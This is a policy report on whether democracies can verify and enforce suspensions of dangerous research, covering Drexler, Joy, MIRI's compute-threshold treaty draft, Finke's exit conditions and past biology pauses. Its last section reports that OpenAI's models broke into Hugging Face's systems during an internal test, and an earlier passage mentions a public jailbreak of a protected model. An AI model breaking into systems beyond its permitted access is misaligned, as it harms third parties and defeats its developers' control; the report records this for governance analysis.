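# Can a Democracy Stop a Dangerous Technology? Verifying and Enforcing an International Suspension of Research

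## The question and its first full statement

A research suspension halts a defined kind of research or development for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Scientists and campaigners have called for suspensions of work ranging from gene-splicing experiments, in the 1970s, to the development of the most capable AI models, since 2023. The hardest case is a democracy that fears a technology other countries also want. Its government can stop the work at home, but can it get every other country to stop too? Could anyone verify that the others had stopped, or enforce the suspension if they had not?

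In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler asked this question about nanotechnology and artificial intelligence and considered the possible answers one at a time. He concluded that simply suppressing the research would fail. Much of today's debate over AI still follows his framing, so this report starts with his reasoning, after defining a few terms.

### Terms

A suspension, also called a pause or moratorium, is temporary, while a ban has no planned end. The difference matters because a government that doubts it could maintain a restriction forever might still maintain one for five years.

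Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Enforcement is whatever they do to prevent, stop or respond to a violation. An agreement can lack both. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), the policy scholar James Hughes pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included no mechanism for investigating or punishing anyone.

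A dual-use technology has both harmless and dangerous uses. Nuclear power is the standard example, since the industry that fuels reactors can also produce material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks civilian nuclear programmes with accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, which are together called safeguards.

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Training creates or improves a model, and inference runs a finished one. Both use compute, which means computing work or capacity. Engineers count the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute yields. It rises as methods improve, so the same chips can do more from one year to the next.

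Molecular manufacturing, or atomically precise manufacturing, is the proposed building of objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Drexler called such a machine an assembler, and he most feared the replicator, an assembler that could copy itself. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looked into the idea in about 2015, had a less exotic worry, which was that the technology would probably let people design new weapons easily and produce them cheaply, at scale, from an extremely small manufacturing base.

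### Four ways to stop research

Drexler, writing during the Cold War, expected assemblers and advanced AI to give the first power to master them a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. He thought the democracies, taken together, were ahead. His twelfth chapter considers how they might stop the race, beginning with the individual.

A researcher can decline to do dangerous work. Drexler remarked that most people already abstain, since most people are not researchers. Abstaining makes no difference, because somebody else does the work.

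Citizens can also lobby for laws against certain research in a city, a country or an alliance. Drexler granted that they might succeed, but he thought success would be the problem, because a popular movement can halt research only where the people hold power. Its greatest possible success would therefore leave a more repressive state in the lead. He found some sense in unilateral nuclear disarmament, since nuclear weapons can smash an army but cannot occupy territory or govern people, and a disarmed population can still resist. With replicators and advanced AI, however, an aggressor could rule or exterminate even a nation of committed resisters. He also understood the appeal of local bans, since stopping a nearby polluter makes the nearby air cleaner, but stopping a nearby laboratory does not end a global danger if others continue the research.

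Drexler thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but he gave two reasons why it would still fail. First, the banned research would be hard to define. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, which distinguishes the work from other activities and makes it possible, at least in principle, to write a ban. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits, so negotiators would have no obvious place to stop. Second, the research could be hidden. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, so inspections can limit the size of a secret force. Replicators would be microscopic and AI software intangible, and Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that a laboratory somewhere, or in the long run a hacker in a basement, was not close to a breakthrough.

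He judged such a ban "almost impossible" to negotiate and enforce. Later in the chapter he writes that adequate verification would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly and intimately, in a relationship as close as the most thorough cooperation. He could therefore conceive of a working check, but it would have been close to joint research.

That leaves force, but military pressure alone would not be enough, because the same problems of detection would remain. The suppressing power would have to conquer and occupy rivals armed with nuclear weapons. Even if it succeeded, the world would then have to trust a proven conqueror to suppress its own research and to watch everyone else constantly. If its attention ever lapsed, the threat would emerge in secret, and nobody would have been free to work openly on defences.

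The whole case comes down to four premises:

1. No natural line separates the dangerous work from ordinary, useful science.
2. The dangerous work can be small or intangible, so inspectors cannot be confident of finding it.
3. A stop that covers only the democracies hands the lead to a more repressive state.
4. Stopping the work by force would require conquest, followed by vigilance without end.

Whether the claims about the missing line and about concealment hold depends on the technology, and can change from one decade to the next. The claim about losing the lead needs an extra assumption, that a small lead decides everything. Drexler made this assumption openly when he wrote that, with swift replicators or advanced AI, a lag of a single day could be fatal. If a country could survive being a year behind, the country in the lead could safely wait for part of that year while the other closed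 the gap.

His argument also has little bearing on a suspension of limited length. He considers a permanent ban, and conquest looks so hopeless because the monitoring would never end. A five-year suspension would need only five years of monitoring, though it would achieve nothing lasting unless someone used that time.

### What Drexler wanted instead

Drexler also rejected a race. He argued that an all-out secret effort would leak because it would involve too many people for too many years, and that Soviet leaders who feared a decisive weapon might attack while they still could. He thought a balance of technology would be too unstable to last, because a day's lag could be fatal. He considered joint development with the Soviet bloc more practical than it sounded, but thought that on its own it would arm both sides without protecting either.

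Drexler wanted the democracies to stay far enough ahead to proceed with caution, because people who think they are losing a race may panic. They should work in sealed laboratories with deliberately limited assemblers, and keep the details of the first breakthroughs secret. He also wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold back particular threats until defences were ready, and he called pressure from alert activists essential. He therefore supported some delay, but warned against believing that it would be enough.

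The defences were to be "active shields", automated or semi-automated systems that protect without threatening. Drexler illustrated the idea with a space-based missile defence that fires only at massive flights of missiles and cannot tell which side launched them. Its owner could not use it to attack anyone or to blockade space. A shield against replicators would resemble an immune system, and Drexler was encouraged that living things have held off viruses and bacteria for a billion years. He also expected automated engineering to run a million times faster than human engineers, giving shield builders a million years' worth of progress in one year.

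This is the weakest part of the argument. Immune systems show only that some defences hold against some attackers, often after terrible losses. The million years of progress would require the leader to already have very advanced AI under control. Drexler supported that assumption only with an analogy, that because institutions manage to check other institutions, AI systems can probably check other AI systems. The defence could therefore exist only if one of the two feared technologies had already turned out well.

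He returned to suppression in *Unbounding the Future*, a later book he co-wrote, which is available online from the Foresight Institute, an organisation he founded. In one scenario, the democracies outlaw nanotechnology after researchers have already published methods for building primitive assemblers. The laws end only the open research. Governments cannot be sure what other governments are doing, so they start secret programmes, some of them inside the democracies, and underground groups join in. In another scenario, the industrial democracies together hold a decisive lead, share research among themselves and restrict what they export to dictators. These scenarios are fictional and prove nothing, but the first adds a risk that the 1986 chapter omits: a poorly verified ban can also leave democracies unaware of research on their own territory.

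### Joy's call to relinquish

The best-known reply came in April 2000 from Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, by which Joy meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had read Drexler with enthusiasm in the 1980s.

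He accepted Drexler's point about concealment and extended it. Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had needed rare materials or large-scale activity, but the new ones might need only knowledge, which small groups or individuals could have. He reached the opposite conclusion to Drexler's from the same premise. If individuals could do the damage, he thought, shields would come too late, and a shield strong enough to work could attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack its own body.

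Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, which later treaties on biological and chemical weapons built on. He called verification a difficult "but not an unsolvable" problem. It gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, which is a version of Drexler's problem of where to draw the line. Joy wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. It would need new protection for companies' trade secrets and an ethical code that obliged scientists to report violations. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy.

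The precedent is weaker than he suggested. As Hughes noted, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their biological weapons programmes after the 1972 convention. The convention also has no mechanism for investigation, which makes it an odd model for what would be the largest verification regime in history.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy within months in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that the developments were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and oversight. His *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* repeats Drexler's first point, that nanotechnology is not a separate field that anyone can simply relinquish. Hughes took Joy's fears seriously but thought governments would never carry out a moratorium on dual-use technologies, including the one that the campaigning organisation ETC was demanding on all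 nanotechnology research. He wanted global regulation, by agencies with the power to verify and enforce it. This is a milder aim but faces the same two difficulties; for example, an agency must find a hidden laboratory before it can regulate it.

### What has changed since 1986

The Soviet Union is gone, and in AI the leader and the follower are now the United States and China. The larger change is that building a frontier model now takes warehouses of specialised chips, whereas Drexler imagined AI as software that a hacker might write in a basement. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon complex at New Carlisle as the largest site in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. By the count of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the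 industry, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Outsiders can see such places. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds them through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their power and compute with the help of permits and company disclosures. The concealment premise is therefore much weaker for frontier training than it was in 1986, though it has not disappeared. One data centre may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models, as Epoch AI notes, and a satellite image of its roof does not show which. A finished model is a file that people can copy. As algorithms become more efficient, a given capability also requires a smaller site.

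By contrast, nobody has built the assemblers needed for molecular manufacturing, though Joy thought in 2000 that the breakthrough was quite likely within 20 years. Scientists have not agreed that the technology is possible. Open Philanthropy found that a review by the US National Academy of Sciences had been inconclusive, and that Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence for such machines.

The nearest thing to a start is work by CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian government. Its May 2026 preprint, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues), describes placing carbon on silicon two atoms at a time. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. Here, molecules standing on a surface act as the tips, and a flat silicon chip above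 them is the workpiece. The operators lower the chip onto one molecule until a bond forms, then pull it back, which leaves a pair of carbon atoms on the chip. They did this nine times at four degrees above absolute zero, using a fresh molecule each time, and made an X of 18 atoms.

The basic step worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. This is impressive chemistry but a long way from manufacturing, because at that rate, without error correction, a structure needing a hundred steps would come out right less than once in a thousand tries. A companion preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports better reliability in removing atoms. Its redesigned molecule removed silicon in all 163 recorded interactions of one type, and the team made structures by removing about ten atoms in sequence. Drexler's own specification, as Open Philanthropy summarised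 it, calls for more than a million operations per second from each device and a one-kilogram object (about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, if made of carbon) in under three hours.

The technology that would best fit his fears about hidden workshops does not exist. His other one does, but for now it depends on some of the most conspicuous buildings in the world.

### What a suspension has to do

Drexler's premises and Joy's reply can be turned into a list of tasks for a suspension. A suspension that fails at any one of them is at risk, however well it does the rest.

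1. It must draw a line that people on both sides of it can recognise, such as a limit on training compute, and state what would end it.
2. It must win consent at home and keep it. Drexler expected would-be suppressors to collide with researchers, companies, armed forces and medical patients, and all of them vote or lobby.
3. It must keep rivals from taking the lead, either by binding them too or by lasting no longer than the leader's margin allows.
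4. It must detect violations, including those in places that nobody has declared.
5. It must answer violations firmly enough that a party expects to lose by cheating.

The last two are subject to the same time limit. A breakout is a party's departure from the agreement, usually secret at first, to gain a decisive lead. If the breakout needs a time *B* to succeed and the other parties need a time *D* to notice it, they have a response window of *B* − *D* in which to act. Enforcement can work only if the response fits within that window. If a violator must first build a new data centre, *B* may include a year or more of visible construction; Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. If the violator already owns the chips and only has to change what they compute, the window could be far shorter.

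## Defining what is suspended and what would end it

A government that joins a suspension has to know which of its own laboratories must stop work and be able to tell whether the other side's have stopped too. It can do neither if the suspension is vaguely defined. Cautious researchers will give up work that nobody meant to forbid, while a cheat can claim that his project is permitted and his accusers will have no measurement to disprove it.

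Arms-control negotiators have often defined restrictions by agreeing on numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives several examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and named the ships that each navy had to scrap. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They had banned all other nuclear tests in 1963, but exempted underground tests because those were hard to detect.

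### A material, an input or a purpose

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons controls the supply of "special fissionable material" and the equipment for making it. Every nuclear bomb needs this material, and inspectors can weigh and seal it. This gives them a natural place to draw a line, which Drexler thought AI and nanotechnology lacked.

Training compute is an input to both harmless and dangerous models, and the same chips do the same arithmetic for each. A compute limit therefore has to be a limit on quantity.

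Negotiators can also define what is banned by its purpose or capabilities. The international protocol on blinding lasers, for instance, bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. This can work for a finished weapon because an inspector can examine its design. It is much harder for AI because the same improvement in training methods may help build both a medical assistant and a superintelligence.

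*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that even "frontier AI" has no agreed definition. Companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit defined it as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Nobody could apply that test to a planned model without first training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training. By the time an evaluator finds a forbidden capability, the developer already has the trained model.

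### The MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley whose staff think AI developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence. They also published the proposal in July 2026, in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

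They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the draft adds a presumption. Anyone who exceeds the numerical limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing. The limits are these:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing.
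- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may do as they like.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

A separate hardware rule requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster permitted without monitoring, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. With 16-bit arithmetic, reaching 10²⁴ would take four years. Such a cluster would therefore be of little use to a violator who wanted quick results, but more useful to one willing to wait, since MIRI's halt might last for decades.

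The cap is low enough that somewhere between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, is over the cap at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. So are DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using these models, but nobody could train another from scratch on the same scale. Scher and colleagues set the cap low on purpose, to leave a margin for better algorithms and because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

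### What the compute line catches and misses

The threshold works best against a developer who trains a large new model from scratch. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model needs 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, says a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that people can train below the threshold is harmless.

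Developers can get around the second condition in several ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and giving a model more computing time when it answers. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

MIRI's separate limit on further training only partly addresses this. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For DeepSeek-R1, that would be less than 4 × 10²² FLOP, well under the 10²³ limit. The draft would therefore stop extensive retraining of an old model but allow ordinary fine-tuning, with inspectors checking the larger jobs.

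A limit on training compute does not cover extra computing used when a model is run. Existing rules have the same gap. The EU's AI Act and American rules on outbound investment use training thresholds such as 10²⁵ FLOP, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, and *Beyond Training* found no compute-threshold regime that imposed obligations on inference. MIRI's draft lets people run existing models freely because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Anyone starting a suspension later would have to make that judgement again. If a model could do research towards superintelligence, inspectors would need to know what it was working on, and Barnett notes that a model trained on thousands of chips may run on just a few.

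Better algorithms make a compute cap less effective even if everyone obeys it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1 in about 15 months. The cap may slow this progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). Scher and colleagues do not rely on that slowdown, and their draft agreement also restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

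This brings back the definition by purpose that the numbers were meant to avoid. The draft restricts training methods that would "significantly" raise general capabilities or "dramatically" cut the compute needed, but gives no measure for either. Instead, a research office would answer questions, sort restricted work into controlled and prohibited, and move the boundary as the field changed. The draft's precedent is the 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default until a commission decided it was safe to publish. A national agency can run such a system, but running one is harder when the United States and China must both accept its decisions.

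The agreement would also stop useful work. Researchers could still develop AI for diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, provided it did not advance general abilities. The coalition could grant exceptions for medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but a better general-purpose assistant would have no obvious route to an exception. To enforce the compute limit, the agreement would also have to stop engineers from designing more efficient AI chips, because a data centre that draws less electricity is easier to hide.

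The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes a more basic objection. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, so fixed thresholds will probably fail. This is a strong argument against a treaty that permanently sets the threshold at 10²⁴. It is weaker against MIRI's draft, which would have a technical body test models trained within the limits and adjust those limits. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for thirty days.

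After that, both the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change. This requirement makes it harder for one government to loosen the limit, but also harder to tighten a limit that has become outdated. If the two countries cannot agree on a cut, the old limit stands and permits more capable models every year.

### Gain-of-function research and nanotechnology

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. American officials have tried several times to distinguish its dangerous forms from ordinary microbiology. Their latest attempt, a policy dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research".

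The new policy can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists of organisms. It covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, if the result could seriously harm society. Less clear cases go to an independent review body.

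In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomed the change. He thought case-by-case review was right for the grey areas because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. An example from Hughes supports him, in which Australian researchers trying to make a viral contraceptive for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the mice it infected. A rule based on the researchers' purpose would have allowed the experiment.

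Other scientists objected that they could not tell in advance what the policy forbade. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy might prove both too loose and too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it would discourage all infectious-disease research. Forty projects that officials had halted in 2025 were to stay halted. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

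Supporters of lists and supporters of outcome-based tests both have a point, because they are worried about different errors. A laboratory can easily check its work against a list, but a list misses new dangers. A test based on outcomes can catch new dangers, but somebody has to forecast the result of an experiment that nobody has done. That is workable for a funding agency, which can refuse the money, but an international inspector would have to persuade a foreign government that its scientists should have expected a dangerous result.

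The dispute over nanotechnology was about which hazard the word referred to. Hughes traces calls for a moratorium, including ETC's, to worries about pollution from nanomaterials, whereas Drexler and Joy feared machines that copy themselves. The American government's definition is broad enough to cover both and, as Open Philanthropy notes, also includes carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning tunnelling microscopes. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on Drexler's work (2015), the word by then often referred to materials science and small devices that had little to do with molecular manufacturing.

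A moratorium on "nanotechnology" would thus have stopped a great deal of chemistry to prevent a machine that nobody could build, while a narrower one on self-replicating assemblers would not have addressed the pollution that worried ETC. The parties to a suspension have to agree on which danger they want to prevent before they can agree on what to suspend.

### Does the line have to be natural?

Drexler was right that AI offers negotiators no obvious place to stop, but a limit does not have to mark a natural boundary. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons, although nothing special happens to a bomb at that yield. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on AI models would be arbitrary in the same way. To be usable, a limit must be on something both sides can measure with roughly the same result.

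Scher and colleagues warn, however, that a precedent shows an arrangement is possible, not that it will work for AI. A 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful today as it was in 1974, but a given amount of training compute yields a better model each year. An arbitrary line for AI can therefore work for a time, if both sides can observe it and keep revising it. Drexler's objection remains strong against the ban on research, where there is nothing to count.

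### What would end the suspension

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They also want an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. These conditions are reasonable, but it would be difficult to tell when they had been met.

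A vague condition can make a suspension last too long or end too soon. ETC wanted its moratorium to last until researchers had investigated all safety issues, which could mean forever, since someone can always think of another issue. A condition such as "expert consensus" can end a pause too soon if companies that are losing money find enough experts to declare the problem solved. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that businesses will try to satisfy the wording regardless of its purpose, and that others may try to keep the restrictions after AI has become safe.

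Finke surveyed major agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that stated what would have to be true for the whole treaty to end. Most only set out how a country could leave. He then rated seven possible conditions for relaxing a cap on training compute for accuracy (how well the condition tracks the real risk), verifiability (how easily the parties can tell that they have met it), sovereignty (how much freedom a country keeps) and precedent (the record of similar conditions in earlier treaties).

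| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
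| Greater preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. In the text, for example, Finke describes the precedent for having no condition as low. The rating for incidents also looks generous. He cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, but he admits that it may be unclear whether to blame the AI or the person using it. Somebody who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident, and a quiet period with old models is weak evidence that new ones are safe.

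Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That ranking favours greater preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. But progress on preparedness is hard to measure. In one test he describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If a treaty had made passing the first test its exit condition, the pause could have ended while the model's protections could still be broken.

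Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He borrowed the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed on binding cuts two years later. But he would impose the restrictions from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

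A country could also leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider's sudden progress towards frontier AI. Finke chose four months because that was the shortest recorded time taken to build a frontier data centre. MIRI would require twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

The two plans differ most in what happens if governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, the suspension continues until the United States and China both agree to relax it, so either can prolong it indefinitely. Under Finke's plan, it ends on a fixed date unless the parties agree to extend it, so a government that wants it to end can refuse. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Finke also warns that with a fixed date, developers who expect no renewal can spend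 the last years preparing to expand as soon as the limits lapse.

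## Suspensions run by scientists, funders and companies

Nobody has tested the exit conditions that Finke and MIRI propose, because no treaty has yet suspended AI research. But free societies have stopped several kinds of research without a treaty. Scientists called for some of these stops, and governments imposed others by withholding funding. In 2026, two leading American AI companies halted parts of their own training. Hughes thought moratoria impractical but accepted that self-regulation could give governments crucial time to write international rules. How much time it gives them depends on why people comply.

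### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria.

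No law backed the request, yet Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere observed it. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method and had the most to gain from going ahead. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of those in the United States depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for money. Cohen also controlled a key ingredient, a small ring of DNA that carried foreign genes into bacteria. He asked laboratories that wanted it to promise not to do the riskiest experiments.

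The signatories had also called for an international meeting, which gave the suspension a natural end point. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need a more secure laboratory and a weakened bacterium that could not survive outside it, and the most dangerous would still have to wait. The full suspension had lasted seven months. The NIH issued detailed rules in June 1976, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a local halt that same year. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as the feared hazards failed to appear.

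In 1977, researchers in San Francisco competing to clone the rat insulin gene used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified under its rules, and later destroyed the material. The moratorium had also covered only research done openly, while the Soviet Union was secretly applying the new genetics to biological weapons.

### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. American government advisers wanted the journals to leave out the methods. On 20 January 2012, during the dispute, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their rules.

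The 60-day pause lasted a year. The researchers ended it in January 2013, although those who relied on American money had to wait for new funding rules. The field was small enough for its leaders to sign one letter, and they had good reason to fear that governments would otherwise impose something stricter. The pause also disrupted the two laboratories less than it might seem, because both had already finished the disputed experiments, and both published them during 2012.

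The next suspension came from a funder, the US government. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 17 October, the White House halted new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop such experiments voluntarily.

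The pause initially covered 21 projects. The NIH let 10 of them continue, and the other 11 stayed on hold until December 2017, when officials replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The government was able to stop active research for three years because it funded the work. It had no such leverage over laboratories with private or foreign money.

President Trump used the same method more widely on 5 May 2025. His executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy, and ended funding for such work in countries of concern, including China. A researcher who broke the terms could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Because a funding rule does not cover research done without federal money, the order also called for a strategy on that research.

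Officials had 120 days to write the policy but took more than 14 months. The policy, issued in July 2026, replaced the suspension with the open-ended prohibition described earlier.

### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations. In 2015, Chinese researchers reported editing embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. Laboratory research could continue. The organisers could not enforce their declaration, but many countries already had laws against such pregnancies. The US Congress also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to attempt one.

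He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos anyway to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, sentencing him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China's rules at the time forbade what he did but carried no criminal penalty of their own, so in 2021 the government made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

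He Jiankui had told several American researchers about his plans. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised He's company, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected in a private email. None of them alerted the public. Joy's proposed code of ethics was meant to prevent this kind of silence.

The punishment probably deterred imitators, at least in China, but it came a year after the births and depended on the Chinese government's willingness to prosecute. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries asked governments to pledge a moratorium of perhaps five years, but governments made no joint pledge. Private money has since entered the field. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. It promised to do that research before attempting any pregnancy, but it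 does not depend on a public funder that could hold it to the promise.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

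The request had unusual authority because some of the signatories had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards one. But compliance has been easy so far. The signatories thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and nobody had a product or a career that depended on finishing one soon.

The suspension will be harder to maintain as permitted research gets closer to creating a mirror bacterium. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, would let chemists make long mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Scientists already disagree about whether to stop before building one.

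### The AI companies' pauses of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first cut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, while smaller-scale training continued.

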